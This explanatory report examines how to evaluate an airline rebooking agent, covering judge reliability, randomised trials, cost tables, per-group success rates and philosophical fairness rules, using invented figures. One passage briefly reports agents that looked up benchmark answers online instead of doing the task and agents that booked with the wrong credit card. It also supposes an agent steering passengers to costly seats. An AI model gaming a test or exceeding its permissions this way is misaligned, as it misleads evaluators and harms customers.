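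Two people independently labelled 120 of the runs and found that 11 contained a forbidden change like that cancellation. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on what information it had. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule, with no model, compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one, and caught all 11.

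Eleven runs are too few for a reliable error rate, and the rule benefited from information about whether a change was due. The rule also doesn't check what the change was, so a ticket to the wrong city would pass. The airline should compare the finished booking with the correct answer for each test case, including the route, date, passengers and price. This matters especially when comparing an agent with a form, because a judge that reads the conversation may give the agent credit for being polite, and the form has no conversation to read.

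People should still read some of the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also point out that many benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

### Evidence from real work

Test cases cannot show how much an agent helps people in ordinary use. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which people are randomly assigned to get the agent or not, or tasks are randomly assigned to allow its use or not.

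*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task; when allowed, developers mainly used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's models. Allowing the tools made tasks take 19% longer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which freelancers using the assistant finished a standard, self-contained exercise 56% faster. The developers in the METR trial already knew their projects well, so the tools probably had less to add.

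METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had also taken part in the earlier trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some developers refused to join as they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. A developer from the original trial also described holding back important tasks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

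The airline can avoid this problem by assigning passengers to groups at random when their flights are cancelled, and counting everyone in their original group, even those who give up and phone. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used this method on 100 commercial websites, randomly assigning 14.8 million visitors to no agent, a specially trained sales agent called Javo, or a general-purpose model with the same interface and tools. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (interval 5.1% to 14.9%) compared with no agent, counting visitors who never opened the chat and subtracting refunds. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, and higher revenue does not show that shoppers were better off. A rebooking agent that steered passengers to expensive seats would also raise revenue. The airline would do better to use the same random assignment but measure a different outcome.

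A trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, shows why measuring only one outcome may not be enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Yiwei Wang, Chuan Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. In the treatment group, an agent handled standard requests, which made up less than a tenth of the chats, while workers supervised it and dealt with the rest. Chats became shorter on average, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem changed little. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the agent handled. Workers could take over without a loss of quality when the agent reached the limits of its ability, but they were less successful when the customer was already frustrated. If Alibaba had measured only speed, the agent would have looked like a clear success. A current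 system might earn better ratings.

### Why users' own estimates of time saved mislead

Passengers and staff may misjudge how much time the agent saves them, though asking them would be far cheaper than running a trial. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing the work, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%.

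People may also be judging how much faster AI makes them, when what matters is how much more valuable it makes their work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about each. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. One explanation is that people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may count the days it would otherwise have taken as time saved, even though the project did not need a dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

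An estimate of time saved can also leave out work that falls on other people. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, the question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so the answers omit time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work. Respondents who said some of their agent use had produced nothing valuable reported the same median hours saved as those who did not.

User satisfaction can't replace measurements of time saved either. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied, though about 60% reported saving less than an hour. People can reasonably like a tool for other reasons, such as making dull work more pleasant. But the airline wants to know whether passengers get a suitable seat sooner, and its logs already record the time from cancellation to confirmed booking.

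### Costing the rebooking agent

Suppose the airline tests all three versions on the same cancelled trips (the figures are invented). Each unresolved case costs $8, mostly to pay the employee who has to sort it out. The running costs include any checking.

| | Resolved | Running cost | Cost of unresolved cases | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu form | 78% | $0.05 | $1.76 | $1.81 |
| Fixed workflow | 88% | $0.20 | $0.96 | $1.16 |
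| Agent | 91% | $1.10 | $0.72 | $1.82 |

The agent resolves the most cases but costs a cent more per case than the form the airline already has. The workflow is much the cheapest. The agent overtakes it only if an unresolved case costs more than

$$u^* = \frac{r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{workflow}}}{p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{workflow}}} = \frac{1.10 - 0.20}{0.91 - 0.88} = \$30$$

The choice therefore depends heavily on *u*. The $8 covers only what the airline spends, not the passenger's lost afternoon. If that were counted too, *u* might well exceed $30, so the airline should decide what *u* includes before anyone sees the results.

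A gap of three percentage points is also hard to establish. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the airline would need about 1,600 cases per version if it tested each version on different cases. Testing both on the same cases can reduce that number, but a test on 200 trips would still provide little evidence of whether the gap is real.

### A narrower release for complicated trips

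Averages can also hide where a design is useful. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) warns that a system with a higher overall score may still do worse on particular tasks. At the airline, a fifth of cases are complicated trips, with several connections or several passengers on one booking. The workflow resolves only 60% of these and the agent 82%, so the workflow costs $3.40 per case and the agent $2.54. About 65 cases for each version are enough to detect the difference in resolution rates.

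For the other four fifths, the figures imply that the workflow resolves 95% and the agent about 93%, so the agent is slightly worse there and costs more. If the airline sends complicated trips to the agent and the rest to the workflow, it resolves about 92% of all cases at an average cost of $0.99. This is better than using either design for everyone and justifies releasing the agent for complicated trips only.

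Alibaba divided the work the other way, giving standard requests to its agent and the rest to people. Both arrangements can make sense. The airline already has a cheap workflow for the standard cases, so its agent is justified only if it helps with the others.

The airline has to recognise a complicated trip before it chooses a design, using facts already in the booking, such as the number of flights and passengers. If its sorting rule sends 80% of complicated trips and 10% of simple ones to the agent, the average cost rises to about $1.11, and most of the saving disappears.

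If the airline noticed the agent's advantage only while looking through the results, the advantage may be due to chance, so the airline should confirm it on new cases. The agent still has to meet every minimum standard on these trips. The airline also has to check results by group, since passengers who need assistance may be especially likely to have complicated trips.

### Do fast-improving models make the comparison obsolete?

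A comparison takes weeks, and a better or cheaper model may arrive before it ends. METR's two trials support this, since the same ten developers took less time with AI in the later one, although the interval for that result includes zero effect. Prices also change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. If the running costs of both the workflow and the agent fell that far, the workflow would cost $1.00 per case and the agent $0.94, making the agent the better choice for the whole service.

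A better model usually improves the workflow as well as the agent, because both use one. Leins and colleagues cite research in which teams of agents helped less once a single agent was already good at the task. A new model can also break an agent that worked, as happened to teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. If the agent is likely to improve soon, that is a reason to test it again soon, but not to release it now, because the airline would be rebooking passengers with the current version.

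Some conclusions also hold despite large changes. Even after the 80% price cut, sending only complicated trips to the agent would cost about $0.68 per case, well below the $0.94 for using it on every trip. The airline can recalculate this in minutes when a price changes, but it has to run the cases again when the model changes. Running 400 cases on both the workflow and the agent would cost about $520 at current prices.

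## Measuring how well the agent serves each group of users

On complicated trips, the rebooking agent resolves 82% of cases and the fixed workflow 60%. That looks like a good reason to release the agent for those trips, but both figures are averages over all passengers. Suppose the airline now sorts its 1,000 test trips by the language the passenger writes in. It does the same for the workflow, which it tested on a separate sample with the same mix of passengers. (These figures are invented too.)

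| | Agent | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who write in English | 765 of 900 (85%) | 530 of 900 (59%) |
| Everyone else | 55 of 100 (55%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| All passengers | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The workflow has translated menus, so passengers who don't write in English do better with it than with the agent. The averages don't show this because they weight each group by its size. The agent's average is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%. Even if the agent failed every passenger in the smaller group, its average would be 76.5%, still well above the workflow's. The airline therefore has to look at each group's results to check its fourth release condition, that the agent serves no group badly.

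### Choosing the groups

The airline should choose the groups before it sees any results, by asking how the agent could fail particular people. A passenger who writes in Thai depends on how well the model handles Thai. A screen reader reads the display aloud piece by piece, so a blind passenger may not reach the price before a countdown ends. The new date may be below the edge of a small phone's screen. Older passengers may phrase requests in ways that the developers' test cases don't include. *ElderBench* (2026) tests phone agents on instructions that older adults worded themselves.

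Skill is harder to define. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) found that technical experience best predicted how well data-science students did on homework with a language model. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers fixed more defects, but people who had used AI agents more didn't fix more. The study had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests grouping passengers by how often they have changed a flight rather than by how often they use AI.

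Some problems appear only when two characteristics combine. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made this kind of testing well known by showing that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. But five languages, three age bands, two kinds of device and the use or non-use of a screen reader already make 60 groups, so the airline should add only the combinations it has a reason to worry about, such as screen-reader users who write in another language. If a button's label is badly translated, these passengers may have no other way to tell what the button does.

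### Evidence on dialects and languages

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents. In the study, real people used a customer-service agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each received four of 18 retail tasks, such as changing an order. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for the second group, compared with 25.2% for the first.

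The gap in success rates between the two dialect groups was wider among older participants. Among people aged 18 to 34, the rates were 49.2% and 41.0%. Among those aged 55 and over, they were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the last figure is based on only 22 people. Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

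GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current agents may do better. The researchers also reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of them to the user alone. A company should still count such failures, because its real customers will also misunderstand things and leave out details.

Many teams save money by having a language model play the user. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty. The rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users were less reliable for the dialect group that the agent served worse, which is a good reason to test with real users.

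Newer models also do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks involving apps such as email and calendars. Each agent's average score across ten other languages was 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than its English score. These scores are generous because they count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and a passenger may get only one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 9.1 points on that measure, 14.0 for a single attempt and 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed.

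Part of such a gap can come from the test itself. One task referred to calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as job titles, and the agent failed every attempt in those languages. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude's gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the automatic grader. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had bilingual reviewers correct a machine-translated test, which raised agents' scores by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 29.7% to 62.4% in Hindi, against 79.4% in English, so the corrections removed about two thirds of the apparent gap and left 17 points. The airline therefore needs native speakers to check its test cases or, preferably, write them.

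The results also depend on which parts of the product are in the other language. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on airline, retail and telecoms tasks in English and five Asian languages. The average success rate was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. It fell to 51% when the tool descriptions, company policies and customer records were also in that language. Language models played the users, and they made more serious mistakes outside English, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole drop. The airline should test the same mixture of languages it plans to offer.

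### Evidence on screen-reader users

There is much less research on how disabled people use agents. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a screen-reader-friendly agent to use on their own computers for three weeks. Running on GPT-5, the agent completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and made partial progress on another 34%. In one case it wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins. The study had no sighted comparison group, so it can't show how much worse blind users fare.

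*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu et al., 2026) tested an agent under some of the constraints that blind and low-vision people face. With its normal access, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of 60 everyday computer tasks. It completed 41.7% when it could use only the keyboard and 28.3% when it saw a magnified part of the screen. These rates don't measure how well disabled people complete the tasks, since they have far more practice at working this way. But an agent that relies on a mouse and a full view of the screen may be hard for them to follow or take over from.

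### What to measure besides success

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 published measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Of the 367 that concerned fairness, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Such measures can miss much of what happens to a person using an agent, so the airline should record at least four other things for each group.

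The first is wrong actions, which a success rate does not distinguish from unfinished bookings. Caciolai and colleagues examined three agents in detail and found that the largest increase in failures in languages other than English came from taking the wrong number of actions.

The airline should also record how long each rebooking takes, because seats may sell out while the passenger waits. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages. On shopping tasks in languages with relatively little training data, such as Lao and Tamil, the agents took 1.14 to 1.71 times as many turns as in English. Agents also sometimes switched to English mid-task. If this happened just before a purchase, a passenger might not be able to read what they were about to approve.

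The third measure is abandonment. If 25 of 100 passengers give up and 60 of the other 75 get a seat, the success rate is 80% among those who finished but 60% among those who started. Some people never start a task at all. Participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues avoided using the agent for banking and passwords, and some stopped using it for whole types of task after it failed at them. If one group makes fewer attempts, that may be a warning sign even if its success rate is rising.

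Finally, the airline should measure how many passengers in each group reach staff who can help, and how long this takes. In the example, the agent leaves 180 trips unresolved, 45 of them for passengers who don't write in English. These passengers are a tenth of all passengers but a quarter of those who need staff, and few of the staff may speak their language. The airline should also break down by group the results of the tests of noticing errors and stopping the agent.

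### How many cases each group needs

The sample-size formula that Ali and colleagues use for thresholds also applies to user groups. To estimate an 80% success rate with 95% confidence, a team needs about 246 cases from each group for a margin of five percentage points, or 62 for a margin of ten. If 2% of passengers use a screen reader, a random sample would need about 12,300 trips to include 246 of theirs. The team needs far fewer trips if it deliberately recruits from small groups, then weights each group by its real share when calculating the overall average.

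Comparing two groups is less precise than measuring one. With 246 cases in each group and success rates near 80%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 people in most groups do four tasks each. The roughly 160 conversations per group contain less information than conversations with 160 different people would, because if the agent misreads how someone writes, it may do so all four times. The researchers used a statistical method that accounts for this. The airline could more simply test one trip per person.

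### False alarms when a team compares many groups

Checking many groups raises the risk of a false alarm, just as measuring many outcomes does. If the agent serves 20 groups equally well and the airline accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each check, the chance of at least one is about 64%, assuming the checks are independent.

Chance can also make the gap between groups look alarmingly large. If the true success rate is 80% for every group and each group has 62 cases, the lowest-scoring group will typically score only about 70%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared groups of users on 20 measures and found one significant difference, which it links to people's knowledge of AI. The difference may be real, but chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons.

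One solution is to divide the 5% risk among the 20 comparisons, so that each has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The airline would then need about 585 cases per group, instead of 246, to keep the five-point margin. It would need fewer cases if it used the first round to find groups with suspicious results and tested only those groups again on fresh cases.

Being too strict also has a cost, since the airline may overlook a group that the agent really does serve badly. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, a paper from August, propose a rule for deciding when a gap justifies action. It considers the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases from the group. The rule then recommends fixing the problem, collecting more data, monitoring it or doing nothing. In simulations,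 it made far fewer mistakes than simpler rules:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap alone | 37.38% | 16.05% |
| Confidence interval alone | 22.70% | 44.83% |
| Combined rule | 3.68% | 4.79% |

These error rates probably make the combined rule look better than it is, because it can postpone a decision to collect more data, and a postponed decision seems to count as neither kind of error. Under weights that Fan and Wang chose, the average penalty for its decisions was only 19% lower than for the rule based on the size of the gap. In 38 audits of benchmark data, the simpler rule recommended a fix in 32 cases, while the combined rule recommended a fix in eight and collecting more data in 20.

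The combined rule did worst where real gaps were very rare. After calibration, its decisions there led to a loss 54.5% higher than the lowest achievable, because it waited too long for evidence. For rare but serious harms, Fan and Wang suggest deliberately sampling the affected group or taking precautionary action. The airline would have to set its own thresholds, since the paper tested the rule on classification models, not agents.

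### Groups the company cannot identify

The airline knows what language a passenger writes in, and its bookings and logs may show their age and device. It usually doesn't know who uses a screen reader, speaks a particular dialect or finds computers difficult. Public complaints are only a rough guide. The Reddit posts that Ma and colleagues classified suggest a problem with equitable access but don't identify which users have it. People got what mattered to them in only 42.8% of the posts about equitable access, the lowest share among six groups of values.

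The simplest method is to ask passengers to volunteer the information. The question should come before the rebooking starts, because people who give up halfway will not answer a survey at the end. Some passengers will still refuse, perhaps because they fear the airline will treat them differently. Their experience may differ from that of the volunteers.

Targeted recruitment gives the airline more control. The airline could pay members of disability organisations or language communities to try the agent on test bookings, without adding anything to its customer records. Seshadri and colleagues recruited mostly through Prolific, an online research panel, and relied on participants' own descriptions of their race and dialect. In Nigeria, where the panel had too few members, they used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. People recruited this way may resemble one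 another. Members of an online panel are probably more comfortable with computers than the average passenger, so a team that recruits only online may underestimate how badly the agent serves people with little technical skill.

The remaining option is a proxy, which is a guess about a user's group based on other data. For example, the airline could treat passengers who never use a mouse as likely screen-reader users. But wrong guesses make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true success rate is 55% for the group and 85% for the majority, and 30% of the people the proxy flags belong to the majority. The measured rate for the flagged people will be 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 85% = 64%, so a 30-point gap will look like about 21 points.

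Proxies also create a privacy risk. The airline would be recording that someone may be disabled or may belong to an ethnic group, which that person never chose to disclose. The record could leak, or another department could use it to set prices. If the airline uses proxies at all, it should calculate only group totals and delete the individual guesses. It should then check any apparent gap with people it has recruited openly.

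### How certain the rebooking agent's results are

The agent's success rate is 55% for passengers who don't write in English (95% interval: 45% to 64%) and 85% for those who do (83% to 87%). The gap of 30 points has a 95% interval of about 20 to 40, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison with the workflow is less certain. The workflow's 70% has an interval of 60% to 78%, which overlaps with the agent's. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and the interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 2 to 28 points, which barely excludes zero. The result deserves more weight if the airline planned the comparison in advance because the workflow's menus were translated. The airline would need about 700 such trips for each version to estimate the difference to within five points.

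The success rate for "everyone else" is also an average. If that group contains ten languages with ten passengers each, the agent might do well in Spanish and fail almost completely in Thai. Ten passengers are too few to measure success in one language, since five successes would give an interval of 24% to 76%. At a success rate near 55%, the airline needs about 95 trips in each language for a margin of ten points. It should also test the menu form in each language, because passengers will keep using the form if the airline doesn't release the agent to them.

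## Whether strong overall results can offset a poorly served group

In the same invented sample of 1,000, replacing the fixed workflow with the agent on complicated trips would resolve 235 more cases for passengers who write in English and 15 fewer for everyone else. Further testing could make both numbers more precise, but it couldn't show whether the gain can make up for the loss, because they fall on different passengers. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules lead to different decisions on the airline's figures.

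### Counting every case equally

The utilitarian rule is to choose whatever produces the most benefit in total. If $w_i$ is how well off person *i* is, the best outcome is the one with the highest sum:

$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N$$

The airline can't measure well-being, so it has to use resolved cases as a proxy. The agent resolves 820 cases and the workflow resolves 600, so under this rule the airline releases the agent to everyone.

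There is a good case for calling this fair, since a stranded passenger counts the same whatever language they write in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) traces another argument, from impartiality, to the economist John Harsanyi. Imagine someone choosing between the two versions with an equal chance of being any of the passengers. They would have an 82% chance of a new flight with the agent and 60% with the workflow, so on those odds they would choose the agent.

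But real passengers already know which language they write in. A passenger who writes in Thai and spends the night in the terminal gets nothing from the 235 extra English-language rebookings, so a higher average does little to justify the outcome to them.

### Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, keeps the idea of adding up benefits but changes how much each one counts. On what he calls the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". The encyclopedia expresses this as

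$$g(w_1) + g(w_2) + \dots + g(w_N)$$

where *g* rises with well-being but more and more slowly. The same gain therefore adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has less.

Parfit's main example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. In the city, where the second child can get treatment, the children's well-being is 20 and 10. In the suburbs it is 25 and 9. The suburbs have the higher total, but many people would choose the city. To justify that choice by giving more weight to the second child, a parent has to count a unit of benefit to that child more than five times as much as a unit to the first.

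For the airline, the corresponding figure is

$$\frac{235}{15} \approx 15.7$$

A minority passenger's case would have to count almost 16 times as much as a majority passenger's to reverse the decision. The minority's loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 cases. The required weight would be well over 100 at the low end and about 8 at the high end. Parfit gives no formula for the right weight and says people must use their judgement. A weight of 16 seems excessive if an unresolved case means a 20-minute phone call, but less so if it means missing a funeral.

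It is also unclear whether the minority passengers are worse off. Under the workflow they get the better service, 70% against 59%. Parfit distinguishes being worse off over a whole life, being worse off at the time, and having more urgent needs. Writing in Thai does not in itself mean any of these. However, a stranded passenger who can't talk to the airport staff may need help more urgently than one who can, which would justify giving that passenger's interests some extra weight. To estimate how much, the airline would have to find out what happens to passengers after the agent fails them.

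### Protecting the worst-off group first

Under John Rawls's maximin criterion, the best arrangement is the one whose worst-off group does best, regardless of how the other groups do. The agent's worst-served group has a 55% success rate and the workflow's has 59%, so by this criterion the airline keeps the workflow, even though the workflow's worst-served group is the English-speaking majority.

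Judging a product by the group it serves worst need not rest on an assumption that the worst will happen. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that the criterion is very different from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gives reasons for it that don't depend on that rule. A central idea in his work is that the people who do worst under an arrangement must be able to accept it, which is easier if every alternative would have left some group doing even worse. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which are very different from a product like an airline's booking software.

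The usual objection to a strict worst-off-first rule is that it gives the worst off absolute priority, however little they stand to gain. In the encyclopedia's example, a pill could either stop one very ill person's headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure a serious chronic illness in any number of people who are slightly better off. Under the rule, the person with the headaches gets the pill. Similarly, if the agent resolved 58% of the minority's cases instead of 55%, the rule would still require the airline to give up 235 majority cases for a difference of about one point.

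The rule also leads to a different choice when applied to individuals. Suppose every stranded passenger is equally badly off. The agent leaves 180 people stranded, 135 of whom write in English, while the workflow leaves 400. Someone who cares only about the worst-off people should prefer the agent. Groups still matter because the airline knows in advance which passengers are likely to do badly, and those passengers may have the same problem with their bank and their doctor.

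### Guaranteeing a minimum, or leaving no group worse off

Some philosophers think that what matters is whether people have enough. In the version the encyclopedia describes, people below a threshold get absolute priority, and above it only the total counts. For the airline, the choice depends on the threshold. With a minimum of 50% for each group, the agent and the workflow both pass, and the agent has the better total. With a minimum of 57%, only the workflow passes, and with 60% neither does. The airline could base the minimum on the share of passengers the phone line rebooks in time.

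Another possible rule forbids any change that leaves a group worse off than before. People make plans around the service they have, and the minority passengers have not agreed to a worse one so that others can have a better one. If the workflow is the baseline, the airline can't release the agent to everyone. But the rule lets even a tiny loss to one group block a release, and it is too easy to satisfy when the baseline is poor. Most passengers now use the menu form. If the form resolves only half of the minority's complicated trips, the agent leaves nobody worse off than today, although the workflow would serve the minority much better.

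### Small gaps and the levelling-down objection

Egalitarians care about how groups compare with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes them as having a presumption in favour of arrangements that advance equality. Some object to inequality because it can cause envy or put some people in the power of others, while others think it is bad in itself. The gap between the two groups is 30 points with the agent and 11 with the workflow, so a rule of keeping gaps small favours the workflow.

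The airline could also close the gap by making the agent worse for English speakers. If their success rate also fell to 55%, the groups would be equal, but nobody would be better off. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is based on cases like this. In his example, if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would not help people who are already blind.

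Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they would call the blinding a terrible act overall. Parfit points out that this does not fully answer the objection, because they still have to say that the result is better in one way. *Equality, priority or what?* (Temkin, 2003) defends egalitarianism against the objection and argues that priority for the worse off is no substitute for it. A company can avoid the dispute by adopting another view Parfit describes, on which people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others brought down.

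### How fairness measures can make a system worse

Levelling down also happens in real software. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains how with a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually the false alarms become too many to justify, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, but then more cancers in white patients will be missed without any benefit to Black patients.

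Few developers would deliberately lower the better-served group's results to close a gap, but standard methods can do it automatically. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, is more confident in some predictions than in others, and changing the least confident ones reduces accuracy the least. A program that must equalise two groups while staying as accurate as possible will therefore change borderline cases in both, raising one group's results and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on public data about incomes and credit. Both toolkits narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-served group's results. Fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, so a reader would not have noticed this decline.

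A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in who sees certain ads, but the settlement's measures did not stop Meta from meeting the targets by showing the ads to fewer people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that, in tests with real ads, Meta's system reduced the differences that the settlement measured. The system also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as housing.

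Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Lowering the better-served group's results then does nothing to meet the requirement. On the income data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without lowering men's, though this reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set such minimum rates. One example, on a collection of skin images, requires the classifier to find at least 70% of the positive cases in every group.

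A minimum has to apply to each group's result separately. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that if developers instead require the same share of each group to be above a threshold, they can meet the requirement by lowering that share in every group. The airline can still treat gaps between groups as a warning. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to using equality to decide which system to deploy.

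### Giving each group the version that serves it better

The airline doesn't have to choose one version for everyone. It could give the agent to passengers who write in English and keep the workflow for the rest:

| | Agent for all | Workflow for all | Agent for English, workflow for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 820 | 600 | 835 |
| English | 85% | 59% | 85% |
| Everyone else | 55% | 70% | 70% |
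| Worst-served group | 55% | 59% | 70% |
| Gap between groups | 30 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Any group worse off than with the workflow? | Yes | No | No |
| Every group at least 60%? | No | No | Yes |

The mixed release resolves the most cases, does the most for the worst-served group, and leaves neither group worse off than under the workflow. Giving minority cases extra weight doesn't count against it, because the minority does as well under the mixed release as it can with either version.

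Only the gap rule still favours giving everyone the workflow, which has a gap of 11 points, compared with 15 for the mixed release. Following that rule would leave another 235 English speakers without a flight and help nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining small gaps with a separate baseline for each group, to make levelling down impossible. Whether this helps the airline depends on the baselines. If they are the workflow's results, 59% and 70%, the workflow meets both and still has the smaller gap. If they are each group's best result from either version, 85% and 70%, only the mixed release meets both.

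### What the mixed release leaves out

The table treats every trip as separate, but passengers compete for seats. When a storm cancels 30 flights, a fast agent may buy the last seats for English speakers while others are still working through the menus. The minority's success rate could then fall below 70%, and the mixed release would leave them worse off. The airline should test both versions together on a simulated storm day. If the agent takes the last seats, the airline could allocate seats in a fixed order that doesn't depend on which version a passenger uses.

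The mixed release could also permanently leave passengers who use other languages with worse service. Raising the agent's resolution rate to 85% in those languages would resolve 15 more cases per 1,000 complicated trips. At $8 each, that would save $120, but running the agent instead of the workflow for those 100 passengers would cost $90 more. The airline would gain only $30, so it would have little financial reason to improve the agent.

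Keeping the agent from everyone until it works in all languages would put much more pressure on the airline, which would lose about $1,070 per 1,000 complicated trips compared with the mixed release. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified as a temporary way to create such pressure. Their example is Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. They suggest developers could similarly delay a system that serves a disadvantaged group unacceptably badly.

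The difference is that the tactic would cause 235 in every 1,000 passengers to miss a rebooking. It would be better to release the agent only to English speakers, set a deadline for it to reach a specified result for other passengers, and fund that work separately. The deadline creates pressure only if the airline is willing to withdraw the agent if it misses the deadline.

If the airline sorted passengers by nationality, it would needlessly send a Thai passenger who writes perfect English to the workflow. Sorting by the language of the message is more accurate, but it could still send passengers to the workflow when the agent handles their language well. The airline could set the default by language, explain that the agent is less reliable in some languages, and let anyone switch. If 20 of the 100 minority passengers chose the agent and had average results, about three fewer cases would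 be resolved, but no passenger would be shut out of the agent.

### A health algorithm that measured the wrong thing

In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

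The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy by race would have found little wrong, even though cost was the wrong thing to predict. The airline could make a similar mistake by counting a case as resolved whenever a passenger gets a seat. Success rates could then be equal across languages even if the agent tended to put passengers who write in Thai on flights eight hours later than other passengers.

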